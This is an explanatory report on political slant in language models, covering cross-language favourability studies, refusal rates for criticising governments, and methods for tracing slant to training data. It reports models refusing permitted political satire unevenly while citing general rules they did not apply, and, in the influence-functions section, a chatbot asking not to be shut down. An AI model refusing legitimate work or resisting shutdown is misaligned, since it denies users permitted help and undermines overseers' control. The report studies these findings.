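A single axis accounted for 54.7% of the variation between the 77 combinations, and the researchers interpret it as running from progressive pluralism to conservative nationalism. Answers in English, French and Spanish fell towards the pluralist end, and answers in the other three languages fell towards the nationalist end. A second axis, which accounted for 11.3% of the variation, ran from criticism of China to support for a free-market world with several centres of power.

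The same models gave different assessments in different languages. Their answers in Chinese were more favourable to people who had supported the People's Republic and much harsher on its critics. Answers in Russian favoured supporters of Russia or the Soviet Union and were more critical of the West, while answers in Arabic favoured advocates of free markets. Answers in English, French and Spanish were very similar, and were relatively positive about people known for human rights, equality, environmentalism or support for the European Union.

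Scores also varied with the developer's region. Models from Western countries gave relatively high scores to people associated with peace, equality, minority groups and human rights. Models from Arabic-speaking countries differed most from the rest and gave the same people relatively low scores. Chinese models were especially critical of China's opponents, and Russian models tended to favour supporters of Russia and of nationalisation.

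The researchers also compared how US models answering in English and Chinese models answering in Chinese treated each person. The people whom the US models treated much better were mostly Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Those whom the Chinese models treated much better were mostly Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders.

Models from different companies in the same country also differed. Among US models answering in English, Google's Gemini was the most favourable to people with progressive causes, while xAI's Grok was relatively favourable to people associated with national sovereignty, central authority and economic self-reliance. Anthropic's and OpenAI's models resembled Grok in this respect, and Meta's resembled Gemini. Among Chinese models, Alibaba's Qwen favoured people linked to sustainability and disadvantaged groups, and Baidu's Wenxiaoyan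 favoured people linked to economic planning. Language and country alone therefore cannot explain which people a model favours, and the companies' own choices probably matter.

It is harder to say how much each factor contributes. For example, YandexGPT supports only Russian and English, while Claude supports all six languages, so comparing Russian with Western models partly means comparing languages. The models also rated their own texts, which adds uncertainty. Having every model rate every description would have helped, but the researchers decided against it because it would have cost more and complicated the analysis.

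Tijl De Bie, one of the researchers, told Dolan (*AI models tend to reflect the political ideologies of their creators*, 2026) that these effects may be "relatively small when considered in isolation". He is concerned that they could add up because so many people use the models.

### Sentiment towards left- and right-of-centre figures

*Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (Rozado, 2025), a report for the Manhattan Institute, a US think tank, uses a left–right scale, which Buyl and colleagues deliberately avoided. It covers 290 public figures, including US presidents, senators, governors, Supreme Court justices and journalists, as well as leaders of other Western countries. Rozado gave each model 15 prompts per figure, drawn at random from a list of neutral prompts such as a request for the most important facts about the person. GPT-4o mini then scored the sentiment of each answer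 towards the figure as −1, 0 or 1.

The 20 chatbots in the study wrote more positively, on average, about left-of-centre figures than about right-of-centre ones. Their scores for right-of-centre figures also varied more. Two experimental models given extra training on left-wing or right-wing text leaned in the intended directions, so the method can detect a strong slant either way.

GPT-4o mini's own lean could account for part of the gap between the two groups of figures, because comparing figures does not cancel it out. Another of Rozado's measures does not need a judge. From speeches in Congress, Rozado took 1,000 two-word phrases that Democrats used disproportionately, such as "gun violence", and 1,000 that Republicans did, such as "balanced budget". Every chatbot's policy recommendations and commentary on public figures, taken together, resembled the Democrats' language more closely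 than the Republicans'. When Rozado applied the measure to a million articles from 48 news outlets, the results correlated at 0.80 with published ratings of the outlets' bias. However, Rozado notes that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday English, in which case an even-handed chatbot would also seem to lean Democratic.

Six base models, which had not been through post-training, showed a much milder tilt in the same direction. Post-training may have strengthened the tilt, but base models also often write incoherently, which would make any tilt harder to detect.

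The two studies agree only partly about individual companies. Rozado's overall ranking, which also draws on policy recommendations and questionnaires, puts Grok among the least left-leaning chatbots and two Gemini models among the most. Buyl and colleagues found much the same. But Rozado's ranking places GPT-4o close to the Gemini models, while Buyl and colleagues found that it resembled Grok. A single ranking is therefore weak evidence about how a company's model will describe a given politician.

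### Approval ratings for world leaders

In *Democratic or Authoritarian?*, Guzman Piedrahita, Strauss and colleagues (2026) asked models directly to evaluate leaders. They adapted 39 questions from public opinion surveys, such as whether the model approves of a leader's handling of the economy or thinks the leader is honest. They left out questions that inherently favor one kind of government, such as those about civil rights. Eight models answered all 39 questions about the leaders of 197 countries, once in English and once in Mandarin.

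The models had to write out their reasoning and then choose one of four answers, from strong disapproval to strong approval. If *x* is the answer on a scale from 1 to 4, its score is

*s* = (*x* − 2.5)/1.5

which runs from −1 to 1. A leader's FavScore is the average of *s* over the questions. The researchers used a standard classification of political regimes to sort the leaders into democratic and authoritarian groups, and then averaged the FavScores in each group.

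| Model | Authoritarian leaders, English | Democratic leaders, English | Authoritarian leaders, Mandarin | Democratic leaders, Mandarin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | −0.03 | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.10 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | −0.09 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.20 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.06 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.22 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.15 | −0.01 | 0.05 | 0.21 |
| Grok 3 Beta | −0.05 | 0.19 | −0.01 | 0.24 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.20 |
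| Qwen3-235B | −0.08 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.20 |
| Ministral-8B | −0.21 | −0.02 | 0.28 | 0.31 |

Every model rated democratic leaders higher in both languages, but the gaps are modest. In English they range from 0.14 to 0.24, or about a fifth to a third of one step (0.67) on the answer scale. The results for Claude and Grok are less reliable because those two models often refused to answer.

All eight models rated authoritarian leaders higher in Mandarin than in English. The gap between authoritarian and democratic leaders shrank for six models and grew slightly for Gemini and Grok. But most models also rated democratic leaders higher in Mandarin. Averaged over the eight models, the score rose from −0.07 to 0.10 for authoritarian leaders and from 0.11 to 0.21 for democratic leaders. So more than half of the rise for authoritarian leaders matches a general rise in approval, and only about 0.06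 is specific to them.

Translation could also explain part of the Mandarin result. *Democratic or Authoritarian?* mentions this possibility alongside state-aligned content in the training data. *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) measured models' positions on a political compass in 14 languages while the models played characters with different ideologies. Changing the language often moved the position by 0.5 to 0.8 points but usually left the characters in the same order. The study therefore treats language mainly as a factor in the measurement, and warns against taking such shifts as proof that a model reasons differently in each culture.

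Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues also asked the models to name role models for 222 nationalities, without mentioning politics. In English, 38% of the people named were political figures, and 36% of those were authoritarian. In Mandarin, the figures were 45% and 42%. The names included Fidel Castro and Bashar al-Assad.

The term "role model" is ambiguous, so such an answer is not necessarily an endorsement. The researchers repeated the test for 20 countries with different wordings. The authoritarian share of DeepSeek V3's political figures in English fell from 33% to 19% when they defined a role model as a positive example, and rose to 69% when they asked for famous people instead. DeepSeek had probably treated the original request partly as one for prominent people. Some authoritarian figures remained even with the definition, which made little difference to some of the other models.

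### Requests to criticise a government

The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested whether models would write criticism on request. The Board is an independent body, funded by Meta through a trust, that rules on disputes about content on Meta's platforms. In March 2026 it sent seven requests in English, from an address in Australia, to ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It used the companies' underlying models rather than their chatbot apps.

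The requests concerned ten jurisdictions. Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities, and the Board calls them restrictive. It calls Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States permissive, because they have no such laws or hardly enforce them. Each request was about one of four targets in a jurisdiction, such as the leader by name or the government as a whole. With five repetitions of each request, the Board collected 13,524 answers.

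Two of the requests were for criticism of the target, one in a protest flyer and the other in a satirical limerick. A flyer or limerick that was neutral or praised the target counted as a refusal. The models refused 14% of these requests for permissive jurisdictions and 34% for restrictive ones. After allowing for differences between models, jurisdictions and targets, the Board estimated that the odds of a refusal were 8.6 times as high for restrictive jurisdictions. The confidence interval, 2.75 to 27.1, lies entirely above 1 but is too wide to establish the size of the difference.

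Refusal rates varied widely between models. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of these requests, and GPT-5.2 refused about equally often for permissive and restrictive jurisdictions (23% and 24%). Llama 4 Maverick refused none for permissive jurisdictions and 30% for restrictive ones, Gemini 3 Pro refused 1% and 30%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 16% and 59%. A model can therefore criticise governments everywhere when asked, and the overall rates of 14% and 34% do not describe any of the ten models particularly well.

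Taiwan does not fit the pattern. It protects political speech, yet it had the fifth-highest refusal rate of the ten jurisdictions. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused 47.5% of requests about Taiwan but only 7.5% of those about the other permissive jurisdictions. Taiwan's laws cannot explain this, but the model may have treated Taiwan as sensitive for other reasons, such as its dispute with China.

### Policies that the models applied unevenly

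In some refusals, the model cited a general rule that it did not follow elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5 declined four of five requests for a flyer against President Erdoğan of Turkey. In one refusal, it wrote that its decision "applies to any political figure, regardless of country". It also declined all five requests about each of Xi Jinping, Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman and the king of Thailand. But it produced all five flyers against Donald Trump, all five against King Charles and four against Gabriel Boric, then president of Chile.

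Gemini 3 Pro likewise refused three of five flyers against Xi, and in one case wrote that it does not attack or critique specific world leaders. It produced every flyer the Board requested against Trump, Charles, Boric and Erdoğan. In other refusals it cited Thailand's laws against insulting the monarchy, although the requests came from Australia, where those laws did not apply.

The stated rule cannot fully explain the refusals, because if the model actually followed it as a general rule, it would have refused the flyers against Trump too. The test does not identify the actual cause, which could be training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture. Gemini also wrote all five flyers against Erdoğan, so a restrictive law does not always lead to refusal.

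### Opinions about the same governments

Three other requests were for a yes-or-no opinion on whether the target had done a good job, whether the user should support it, and whether there were good reasons to join a protest against it. The models refused 41% of these requests for both groups of jurisdictions. When they did answer, their judgments of job performance did not differ significantly between the groups.

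The other two questions did show differences. The models were more likely to say that the user should support a government in a permissive jurisdiction, but also more likely to say that there were no good reasons to protest against a government in a restrictive one. The Board counts both answers as favourable, so the models look friendlier to permissive governments on the first question and to restrictive governments on the second.

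The models' written reasoning suggests why. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive jurisdictions, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers for permissive jurisdictions. "No" often seems to have meant that protest would be dangerous, which is compatible with a low opinion of the government. Whenever Llama 4 Maverick answered a question about supporting a restrictive government, it said no, usually citing human rights, yet it often advised against protesting against the same governments.

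Risk is a less convincing explanation for some of DeepSeek's answers. DeepSeek-V3 answered all 60 opinion questions about China favourably, and DeepSeek-R1 did so for 84% of 56. DeepSeek-R1 gave favourable answers only 2% of the time for Turkey, which is also restrictive. General caution about restrictive countries would not produce such a gap. Grok 4 Fast gave favourable answers only 2% of the time for China and 3% for the United States, which looks more like a habit of saying that any government deserves criticism. The samples behind these rates are small, and models that seldom refused had more influence on the overall results.

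### Willingness to criticise and favourability

Both patterns appear in Llama 4 Maverick, which was in the FavScore study and the Board's test. In English it rated democratic leaders at 0.21 and authoritarian leaders at 0.06. It also wrote every critical flyer and limerick requested about permissive jurisdictions but refused 30% of those about restrictive ones. Its ratings and its answers about support indicate that it prefers the permissive governments, but an investigator who took its refusals as approval would conclude the opposite.

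A model's rating of a leader can differ from its willingness to write a flyer without contradiction. The rating depends mostly on how the model assesses the leader, while the decision to write a flyer can also depend on possible harm to the user, local law and the developer's rules about political material. Similarly, a print shop owner might despise a king but refuse to print leaflets against him because they are illegal, and then print jokes about a prime minister they voted for.

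Willingness to criticise must therefore be measured separately. Let *r* be the share of requests for criticism that the model refuses. *r* can be high or low at any value of the favourability score *v*, and one can rise while the other falls when the target changes.

Refusals can also distort *v* itself, because a text the model never wrote has no score. Suppose a model's descriptions of ten dissidents would score 0.2 for seven and −0.8 for three, for an average of −0.1. If the model refuses to write about those three, the average rises to 0.2, and its descriptions of dissidents seem favorable overall. Buyl and colleagues dropped refusals from their averages, and so did Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues. The second group checked for this problem and found that refusals did not depend systematically on whether the leader was democratic or authoritarian. Studies that compare averages should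 report refusal rates beside them.

### What an empty prompt leaves unexplained

When the user has supplied no text, a warm description of an activist has at least three possible explanations. The model may favour the activist. It may only be repeating the tone of its training data. Or the activist may have done admirable things, which any accurate account would mention.

When US and Chinese models describe the same Hong Kong politician differently, the politician's record cannot explain the difference, because it is the same for both. The models may still have been trained on different facts about that record, or on different newspapers. Buyl and colleagues did not try to identify the causes, because most developers disclose too little about how they made their models.

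Rozado's comparison and the FavScore study are harder to interpret because they compare different people, so a gap between two groups could be due to the model, the people or both. The left- and right-of-centre figures in Rozado's list may differ in their achievements, scandals or years in office. Authoritarian leaders differ from democratic ones by definition, and a model that accurately reported how a leader had suppressed opponents would give that leader a lower score.

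It is just as hard to tell whether a model's descriptions reflect its own stance or repeat the tone of its training text. In another invented example, suppose that the training text about one senator has an average favourability score of 0.3 and the text about another averages −0.1. If a model repeats that tone, its descriptions of the two senators will also score 0.3 and −0.1, a gap of 0.4. A second model, trained on equally favourable text about both, could produce the same scores by adding a lean of its own. A reader could not tell the two models apart from their descriptions alone.

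Opinion polls do not provide the missing standard. *Do LLMs Track Public Opinion?* (2026) compared polls from the 2024 US presidential election with models' predictions of how favourably the public saw the candidates. Many models missed Kamala Harris's ratings by more than 20 to 30 percentage points, but their errors for Donald Trump were much smaller. Even a perfect prediction would only show what the public thinks, and a fair description of an unpopular senator need not be unfavourable.

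## Tracing a slant to the training data

An investigator has to examine a model's training text to tell whether the model is repeating the tone of that text or adding its own slant. The investigator can search the text for passages that match the model's description of a politician, estimate how much each document contributed to the description, or compare the slant of the whole collection with the slant of the model's answers. All of these methods require access to the data, which most companies keep private. Much of the research therefore uses open models such as OLMo, whose developer, the Allen Institute for AI, publishes the training data.

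### Searching for matching passages

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool that searches all of an OLMo model's training data, about 3.2 billion documents, for the longest word-for-word matches with a response. Many matches are common phrases, such as "a member of the Senate", so the tool multiplies together the frequencies of the words or word fragments in each match and keeps the matches with the lowest results, which tend to be long or contain rare words. It then retrieves up to ten documents for each remaining match and ranks them by how closely their vocabulary resembles that of the conversation. The tool uses a sorted index, which works much like looking up a word in a dictionary, so a typical response takes about 4.5 seconds.

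Suppose an OLMo model writes that Marlow "twice declined to discuss a family trust". The tool might find those words in an article about another politician. The model could have learned the phrase there or elsewhere, or put it together from common words. Liu and colleagues warn users not to treat the retrieved documents as causes of the response or evidence for it. Because the results are limited to ten documents, they also do not show how common a phrase or an attitude is in the data.

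Exact matching also fails when the wording changes. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested the tool on code in which the researchers had renamed the variables. It did well on snippets of seven tokens (words or word fragments), but on snippets longer than 15 it often failed to rank the true source first, because each new name interrupted the match. Political prose would probably cause a similar problem. If a hundred columnists each express distrust of secretive senators in different words, a model might summarize their descriptions as "evasive", and no single passage would match.

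### Estimating each document's influence

A more direct test is to retrain the model without a document, but testing each document would require a separate training run. Influence functions, a technique from statistics, estimate the effect of removing a document without retraining the model. In *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023), Grosse, Bae and colleagues applied them to models with up to 52 billion weights.

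The investigator first chooses a number *f* that captures the behaviour of interest. For Marlow, *f* could be the log-probability that the model calls her "evasive" minus the log-probability that it calls her "careful". Let θ stand for the model's weights, *z* for a training document and *L*(*z*, θ) for the model's loss on that document, which is high when it predicts the text badly. The influence of *z* on *f* is

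*I*(*z*) = −∇*f*(θ)ᵀ *H*⁻¹ ∇*L*(*z*, θ)

The gradient ∇*L*(*z*, θ) is the direction of weight change that raises the loss on *z* fastest. Training on *z* pushes the weights the opposite way, hence the minus sign. The Hessian, *H*, describes how the loss on the whole training set curves as the weights change. Multiplying by its inverse allows large changes in directions that hardly affect predictions of the other documents, and only small changes in directions that would make those predictions much worse. The gradient ∇*f*(θ) then converts the change in the weights into a change in *f*. If there are *N* training documents, removing *z* should change *f* by about −*I*(*z*)/*N*.

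*H* has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with 52 billion weights it would have about 2.7 × 10²¹ entries. Grosse and colleagues replaced it with an approximation that treats the network's layers separately and needs much smaller matrices. They still had to compute a gradient for every document they considered, and could search only a fraction of the training data.

"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" looked for the training passages that most influenced a chatbot's request not to be shut down. In a model with 810 million weights, the most influential passages merely shared words with the request, such as "continue" and "existing". In a model with 52 billion weights, the most influential passage was from a story about a spaceship's computer that seems lonely and pleads with its crew to stay. In larger models, influential text can share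 a theme with the output without sharing its wording, so a search for exact matches would miss it. Influence was also spread over many passages. If political descriptions work the same way, no single article will explain why a model calls a politician "evasive".

Influence functions also have known failures. Grosse and colleagues acknowledge that, for neural networks, the formula poorly predicts what retraining would do. They also found that a passage's estimated influence fell almost to zero when its key phrases appeared in the opposite order.

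According to *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026), the method may also miss a group of similar documents if removing them has an effect only when all of them are removed. This matters for politics because newspapers often run similar stories. To check their estimates, the researchers trained 270 versions of a model with just 67 million weights, which they could not have done at a much larger scale.

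The answer also depends on the method. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (Schoenegger and Roth, 2026) compares 12 ways of scoring training documents. Some use gradients, as influence functions do, while others use the model's internal states, similarity in meaning or word overlap. Rankings from different types of method agreed little. *Under the Influence* (2026) reports that earlier tests on pretraining data had not explicitly checked whether high-scoring documents had the property supposed to explain the model's behaviour.

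In *f-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) tried two methods on a slant whose source they knew. They added 50 slanted examples about Joe Biden to a set of instructions and answers, then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on it. One example lists two of Biden's diplomatic initiatives, then adds that critics think they "may be more about optics than effective change". On ten two-choice questions about Biden, negative answers rose by 40% compared with a model trained without those examples.

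The researchers then ranked all the training examples by their estimated influence on those answers. An existing method, LESS, put 44% of the planted examples in the top fifth of the ranking, compared with the 20% expected by chance. The researchers' own method, which allows for random variation during training, put just over 60% there. Even this method left nearly 40% of the planted examples outside the top fifth, although the dataset was small and the slant was artificially strong. Finding the source of a faint slant in billions of documents would be much harder.

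### The political make-up of training data

In *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) compared the politics of entire datasets with the politics of the models trained on them, rather than trying to trace individual answers. They chose OLMo 3, Falcon2 and Pythia because these models' training data is public and does not overlap.

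The researchers sampled between about 145,000 and 474,000 English documents from each dataset, leaving out collections of code and mathematics. Two language models labelled each document left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. The neutral group included everything without an evident slant, such as arithmetic problems and football reports.

| Dataset | Use | Left-leaning | Right-leaning | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
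| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, most of pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, last part of pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 |
| SFT data | OLMo 3, training on example conversations | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.29 |
| DPO data | OLMo 3, training on preferred answers | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.47 |

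Left-leaning documents were 1.66 to 6.29 times as common as right-leaning ones. The highest ratios came from the much smaller post-training datasets, and in the pretraining data the ratio never exceeded 2.55.

The researchers then measured stances on eight policy issues, including migration, social welfare, and law and order. They had another model, GPT-5.4 mini, judge whether each political document supported or opposed each policy. If *A* documents support a policy and *B* oppose it, the dataset's stance is (*A* − *B*)/(*A* + *B*). In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported stronger environmental protection and 313 opposed it, giving a stance of 0.54. On restricting migration, 459 documents were in favor and 533 were opposed, giving a stance of −0.07.

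To measure the models' stances, the researchers used 239 statements from European voting-advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare. They gave each model 72 versions of every statement, 30 times each, and scored its answers from −1 (consistent opposition) to 1 (consistent support). Across the eight issues, the models' stances had an average correlation of 0.88 with those of their datasets. Correlations ranged from 0.66 for Pythia, which was not statistically significant, to 0.96 for OLMo 3 after training on example conversations.

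### How much the correlation shows

A correlation over eight issues is imprecise. Falcon2's is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.46 to 0.98. The average also covers seven pairs of model and dataset, but five involve versions of OLMo 3, so it is based on only three independent models.

The classifiers also made errors. In a test on news articles, the political-leaning classifier identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the true imbalance could be larger than reported. Other errors could exaggerate the imbalance. The classifier's instructions give "estate tax" as an example of left-leaning language, although that is the official name of the US tax. About 94% of Dolma 3 is neutral, so wrongly labelling 1% of the neutral documents as left-leaning would account for about a quarter of the left-leaning total.

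Ceron and colleagues also counted documents from well-known US news outlets. In the three datasets that record web addresses, 80% to 86% of the documents they could match to an outlet came from left-leaning ones. But 74 of the 94 outlets on their list were left-leaning, so an equal number of documents from each outlet would have given 79%.

A larger problem is that the datasets resemble one another. The stances in RefinedWeb and the Pile have a correlation of 0.997. Mathematically, Falcon2's stances must then have a correlation of at least 0.84 with those in the Pile, which was not part of its training data. A model can therefore match a dataset closely without learning anything from it. The result fits the view that models absorb their politics from web text, but it cannot show that a particular dataset gave a particular model its lean. Ceron and colleagues say that their correlations do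 not show what would happen if developers changed the data.

These results, like those of other research on policy issues, may not apply to descriptions of politicians. A more relevant study would score how favourably a dataset describes each of several hundred politicians, then compare those scores with scores for the model's descriptions. Scoring this many politicians would reduce the role of chance, although a politician's actual record could still affect both scores.

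### Adding state media to a model's training

Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *State media control influences large language models*, went further and changed the training data. They mainly studied China, where the Communist Party's Publicity Department sends newspapers scripted articles to print. The researchers collected 530,694 such articles and added 198,872 from Xuexi Qiangguo, an app that distributes officially approved content.

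They first looked for this material in CulturaX, a public training dataset drawn from the web. About 3.1 million of its Chinese documents, or 1.64%, shared long sequences of words with the state material, about 41 times the number of documents from Chinese Wikipedia. Among documents that mentioned political leaders and institutions, the share ranged from 3% to 24%, depending on the keyword. Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites, so most of the state's wording reached the dataset through other websites.

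The researchers then tested whether commercial models, whose training data is private, had memorised the material. They gave each model the first ten words of distinctive 20-word phrases from state media. The models completed between 3% and almost 10% of the phrases nearly word for word, which suggests the text was in their training data.

For the main experiment, the researchers continued pretraining three copies of Llama 2 13B, which had seen very little Chinese. They trained one on scripted news, one on news on similar topics that the state controlled but had not scripted, and one on ordinary Chinese web text from CulturaX. They then gave all three copies, and a comparison model without the extra Chinese text, the same post-training on English instructions. The models answered 144 questions about China's leaders, institutions and political system, and GPT-4o judged which of two answers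 was more favourable to China's government.

All three kinds of Chinese text made the answers more favourable, but scripted news had the strongest effect. After training on only 6,400 scripted articles, the model gave more favourable answers in Chinese than the comparison model almost 80% of the time. When asked in Chinese whether China is an autocracy, the comparison model answered yes, while the model trained on 64,000 scripted articles answered no and described China as a democratic country.

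The copies differed only in their additional training text, so the experiment shows that such text can cause a slant. The comparison with unscripted news shows that the topic alone was not responsible. The result is less certain to apply to commercial models. The articles came at the end of Llama 2's pretraining, when new text probably has more effect, and the researchers do not know how closely this resembles what companies do.

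### Signs of the same effect in commercial models

If state media has a similar effect on commercial models, their answers about China should be more favourable in Chinese than in English. The researchers put the same questions to GPT-3.5 in both languages and translated the answers so that readers could not tell which language each was originally written in. Nine research assistants chose the answer originally written in Chinese as more favourable to China 75.3% of the time. For questions about other subjects the figure was 52.8%, close to chance. Answers in Chinese are therefore unlikely to be more favourable about every subject, a possibility that the approval ratings for world leaders had not ruled out.

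With GPT-4o and Claude Opus as judges, the figure for questions about China was 72.6% for GPT-3.5, 84.0% for GPT-4o, 68.8% for Claude Sonnet and 88.2% for Claude Opus. The pattern also held for real users' questions about Xi Jinping or the Communist Party.

Waight and colleagues then looked at 37 countries, each home to at least 70% of the world's speakers of its national language. Where the press was less free, models described a country's government and institutions more favourably in its own language than in English. The team found no such tendency when they asked about the United States and China in the same languages. Messing, one of the researchers, later repeated the main tests on newer models. Across 38 countries, press freedom correlated at −0.89 with how favourable the answers were. The newer models had also memorised much more of the Chinese state material.

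The comparison between countries shows only a correlation. Countries with little press freedom also censor critics and differ in many other ways, so text in their languages may contain less criticism of the government even outside state media. But the Llama 2 experiment shows a mechanism that would produce the same pattern, and it may partly explain why Buyl and colleagues found answers in Chinese more favourable to supporters of the People's Republic. Smaller languages may be especially exposed to this effect. *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries* (2026), which presents a collection of 118 million state media articles, found that state media makes up as much as 17.8% of web data in Uyghur.

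### What each training stage contributes

A lean could come from pretraining, post-training or both. If developers publish the intermediate versions of a model, an investigator can put the same questions to each version. If *m*₀ is the base model and *m*₁ is the model after post-training, then with the other inputs fixed, post-training changed the favourability score *v* by *v*(*m*₁) − *v*(*m*₀).

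Ceron and colleagues could make this comparison only for OLMo 3, the one model in their study with public versions and data for every stage. Before any post-training, the base model already leaned the same way as the later versions on all eight issues. Its stances correlated at 0.91 or 0.92 with those in its pretraining data, slightly below the 0.96 between the next version's stances and those in the data used to train it.

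Post-training could still have strengthened these slants. Political documents made up about 2.5% of the post-training data, compared with 5.4% of the pretraining data, but they were more one-sided. On five of the eight issues, the example conversations used in post-training expressed a significantly stronger stance than the pretraining data.

The models' scores don't show how much post-training changed their stances, because base models are bad at following instructions. Suppose a base model supports a policy in 60% of its answers and opposes it in 40%, for a stance of 0.2, and after post-training the figures are 90% and 10%, for a stance of 0.8. Post-training may have strengthened the model's support, or the base model may have leaned just as far but misread many of the questions, making its answers partly random.

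Experiments that change one stage at a time avoid this difficulty. Waight and colleagues changed only the pretraining text, and the resulting slant survived ordinary post-training. Panda and colleagues changed only the post-training data and found that 50 examples were enough to make a model more negative about Biden. Either stage can therefore give a model a slant on a political figure or government. Neither experiment tested whether post-training designed to make a model even-handed would remove a slant from pretraining.

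### What finding the source settles

The slant in the Llama 2 experiment is very easy to trace because the researchers put it there themselves. Yet the resulting model praised China's political system even when the questions contained no state media, so by the working definition it had acquired a stance. The opinion arguably began with the Publicity Department, but the model would now express it in any conversation on the subject.

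When a user pastes a state newspaper article into the prompt and asks for a summary, the user knows where the praise came from and can remove the article, and the model can name the newspaper as its source. But a model that absorbed the same praise in training may repeat it as its own description, with no sign of who first wrote it. Waight and colleagues worry that models could in this way make a government's messages look like objective information.

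Knowing the source of a slant helps developers decide what to do about it. They have a reason to filter the training data if the slant comes from copied propaganda, but may prefer to leave the slant alone if it comes from accurate reporting about a corrupt senator.

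## Whether the supplied text supports what the model wrote

Anyone with both texts can check whether a summary is faithful to its source article. Tracing a slant to a model's training data requires access that few people have.

### How a support check works

A support check has four steps:

1. Split the summary into single claims.
2. Match each claim to the passage in the article that bears on it.
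3. Decide whether the passage entails the claim, contradicts it or leaves it open.
4. Record who makes the claim in the article and who makes it in the summary.

Splitting a text into separate claims matters because one false statement is easy to miss in a paragraph of true ones. In *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection* (2026), a language model copies each claim word for word, because a model that rephrases a claim may silently correct the mistake the checker is looking for. Some rewording is unavoidable, though, because "he voted against it" means little without the rest of the paragraph. Language models split text quite reliably. For *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers read 410 claims that a model had extracted from 15 answers and found one factual error and 13 claims that could not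 be understood without their context.

Here is an invented article about Senator Tom Reyes:

> Senator Tom Reyes missed 31 of this session's 210 votes, more than any other senator. His office said he missed 26 of them while recovering from heart surgery. "He has stopped showing up for the people who elected him," said Carla Dunn, who is running against him. Last week Reyes introduced a bill to reopen two rural clinics.

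A model summarises it like this:

> Tom Reyes missed 31 of 210 Senate votes this session, more than any other senator. He has stopped showing up for the people who elected him. Last week the embattled senator introduced a bill to reopen two rural clinics.

| Claim in the summary | Closest passage | Result | Speaker in the article | Speaker in the summary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reyes missed 31 of 210 votes, more than any other senator | First sentence | Supported | Reporter | Model |
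| Reyes has stopped showing up for the people who elected him | Dunn's quotation | Not supported | Dunn | Model |
| Reyes is embattled | None | Not supported | Nobody | Model |
| Reyes introduced a bill last week to reopen two rural clinics | Last sentence | Supported | Reporter | Model |

In the second claim, the model repeats Dunn's words exactly but states a rival's judgement in its own voice. "Embattled" is harder to judge because the reporter did not write it, but a reader might infer it from the missed votes and the election challenge.

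Two of the four claims pass, so the summary scores 50%. A checker who kept the sentences whole would fail the third sentence because of "embattled", and the score would drop to 33%. Support rates are therefore not comparable between studies that split text differently.

The summary's most misleading feature is that it omits the reason Reyes's office gave for 26 of the 31 missed votes, which was heart surgery. The table has no row for this omission because the check covers only claims that appear in the summary.

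### Mistakes about who is speaking

*AI-Powered Browsers Are Broadly Accurate News Summarizers That Reduce Political Bias* (Xia, Batorski and colleagues, 2026) tested whether news articles supported the summaries written by three web browsers with built-in AI. GPT-5.5 rewrote each of the 41,331 summaries as self-contained sentences and compared them with the article. On average, the article supported 82.8% of a summary's sentences, contradicted 2.5%, and neither supported nor contradicted 14.7%. GPT-5.5's labels matched human labels for 94% of a sample of 880 sentences.

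The researchers also classified the 163 faulty sentences in that sample. Attribution errors were the most common, with 51 cases. Often the summariser had merged "A said X" and "B said Y" into "A and B said X and Y". Only nine sentences contained invented claims. Another 19 added accurate background that was not in the article, so an unsupported sentence can still be true.

Chatbots that search for articles themselves make similar mistakes. For *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a report by the European Broadcasting Union and the BBC, journalists from 22 public broadcasters rated chatbots' answers about the news. They found significant problems in separating opinion from fact in 6% of the answers. Microsoft's Copilot, for example, stated as fact that NATO membership provides the best security guarantees in modern history. Its source was an interview with the politician Alexandr Vondra.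 ChatGPT credited President Zelensky with views that Ukraine's economy minister had expressed.

Models may also change the quotations themselves. *Fair or Framed?* tested seven models that wrote news articles from collections of opinions. In 33% to 38% of the quotations, the models altered a supporter's statement so that it expressed the opposite view, although their instructions forbade distortion. A checker should therefore compare both the wording of each quotation and the speaker's name with the original.

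Simple similarity measures are poor at catching such errors. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, invented a debate about office spending and scored several summaries of it with BERTScore, which compares the meanings of words in two texts. A faithful summary scored 0.79. A summary that swapped the opinions of a supporter and an opponent still scored 0.72, above the 0.62 for a legitimate paraphrase. When the researchers instead extracted each speaker's position from the summary and compared it with that speaker's own words, the score for the summary with swapped opinions fell to 0.50.

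### What a claim-by-claim check misses

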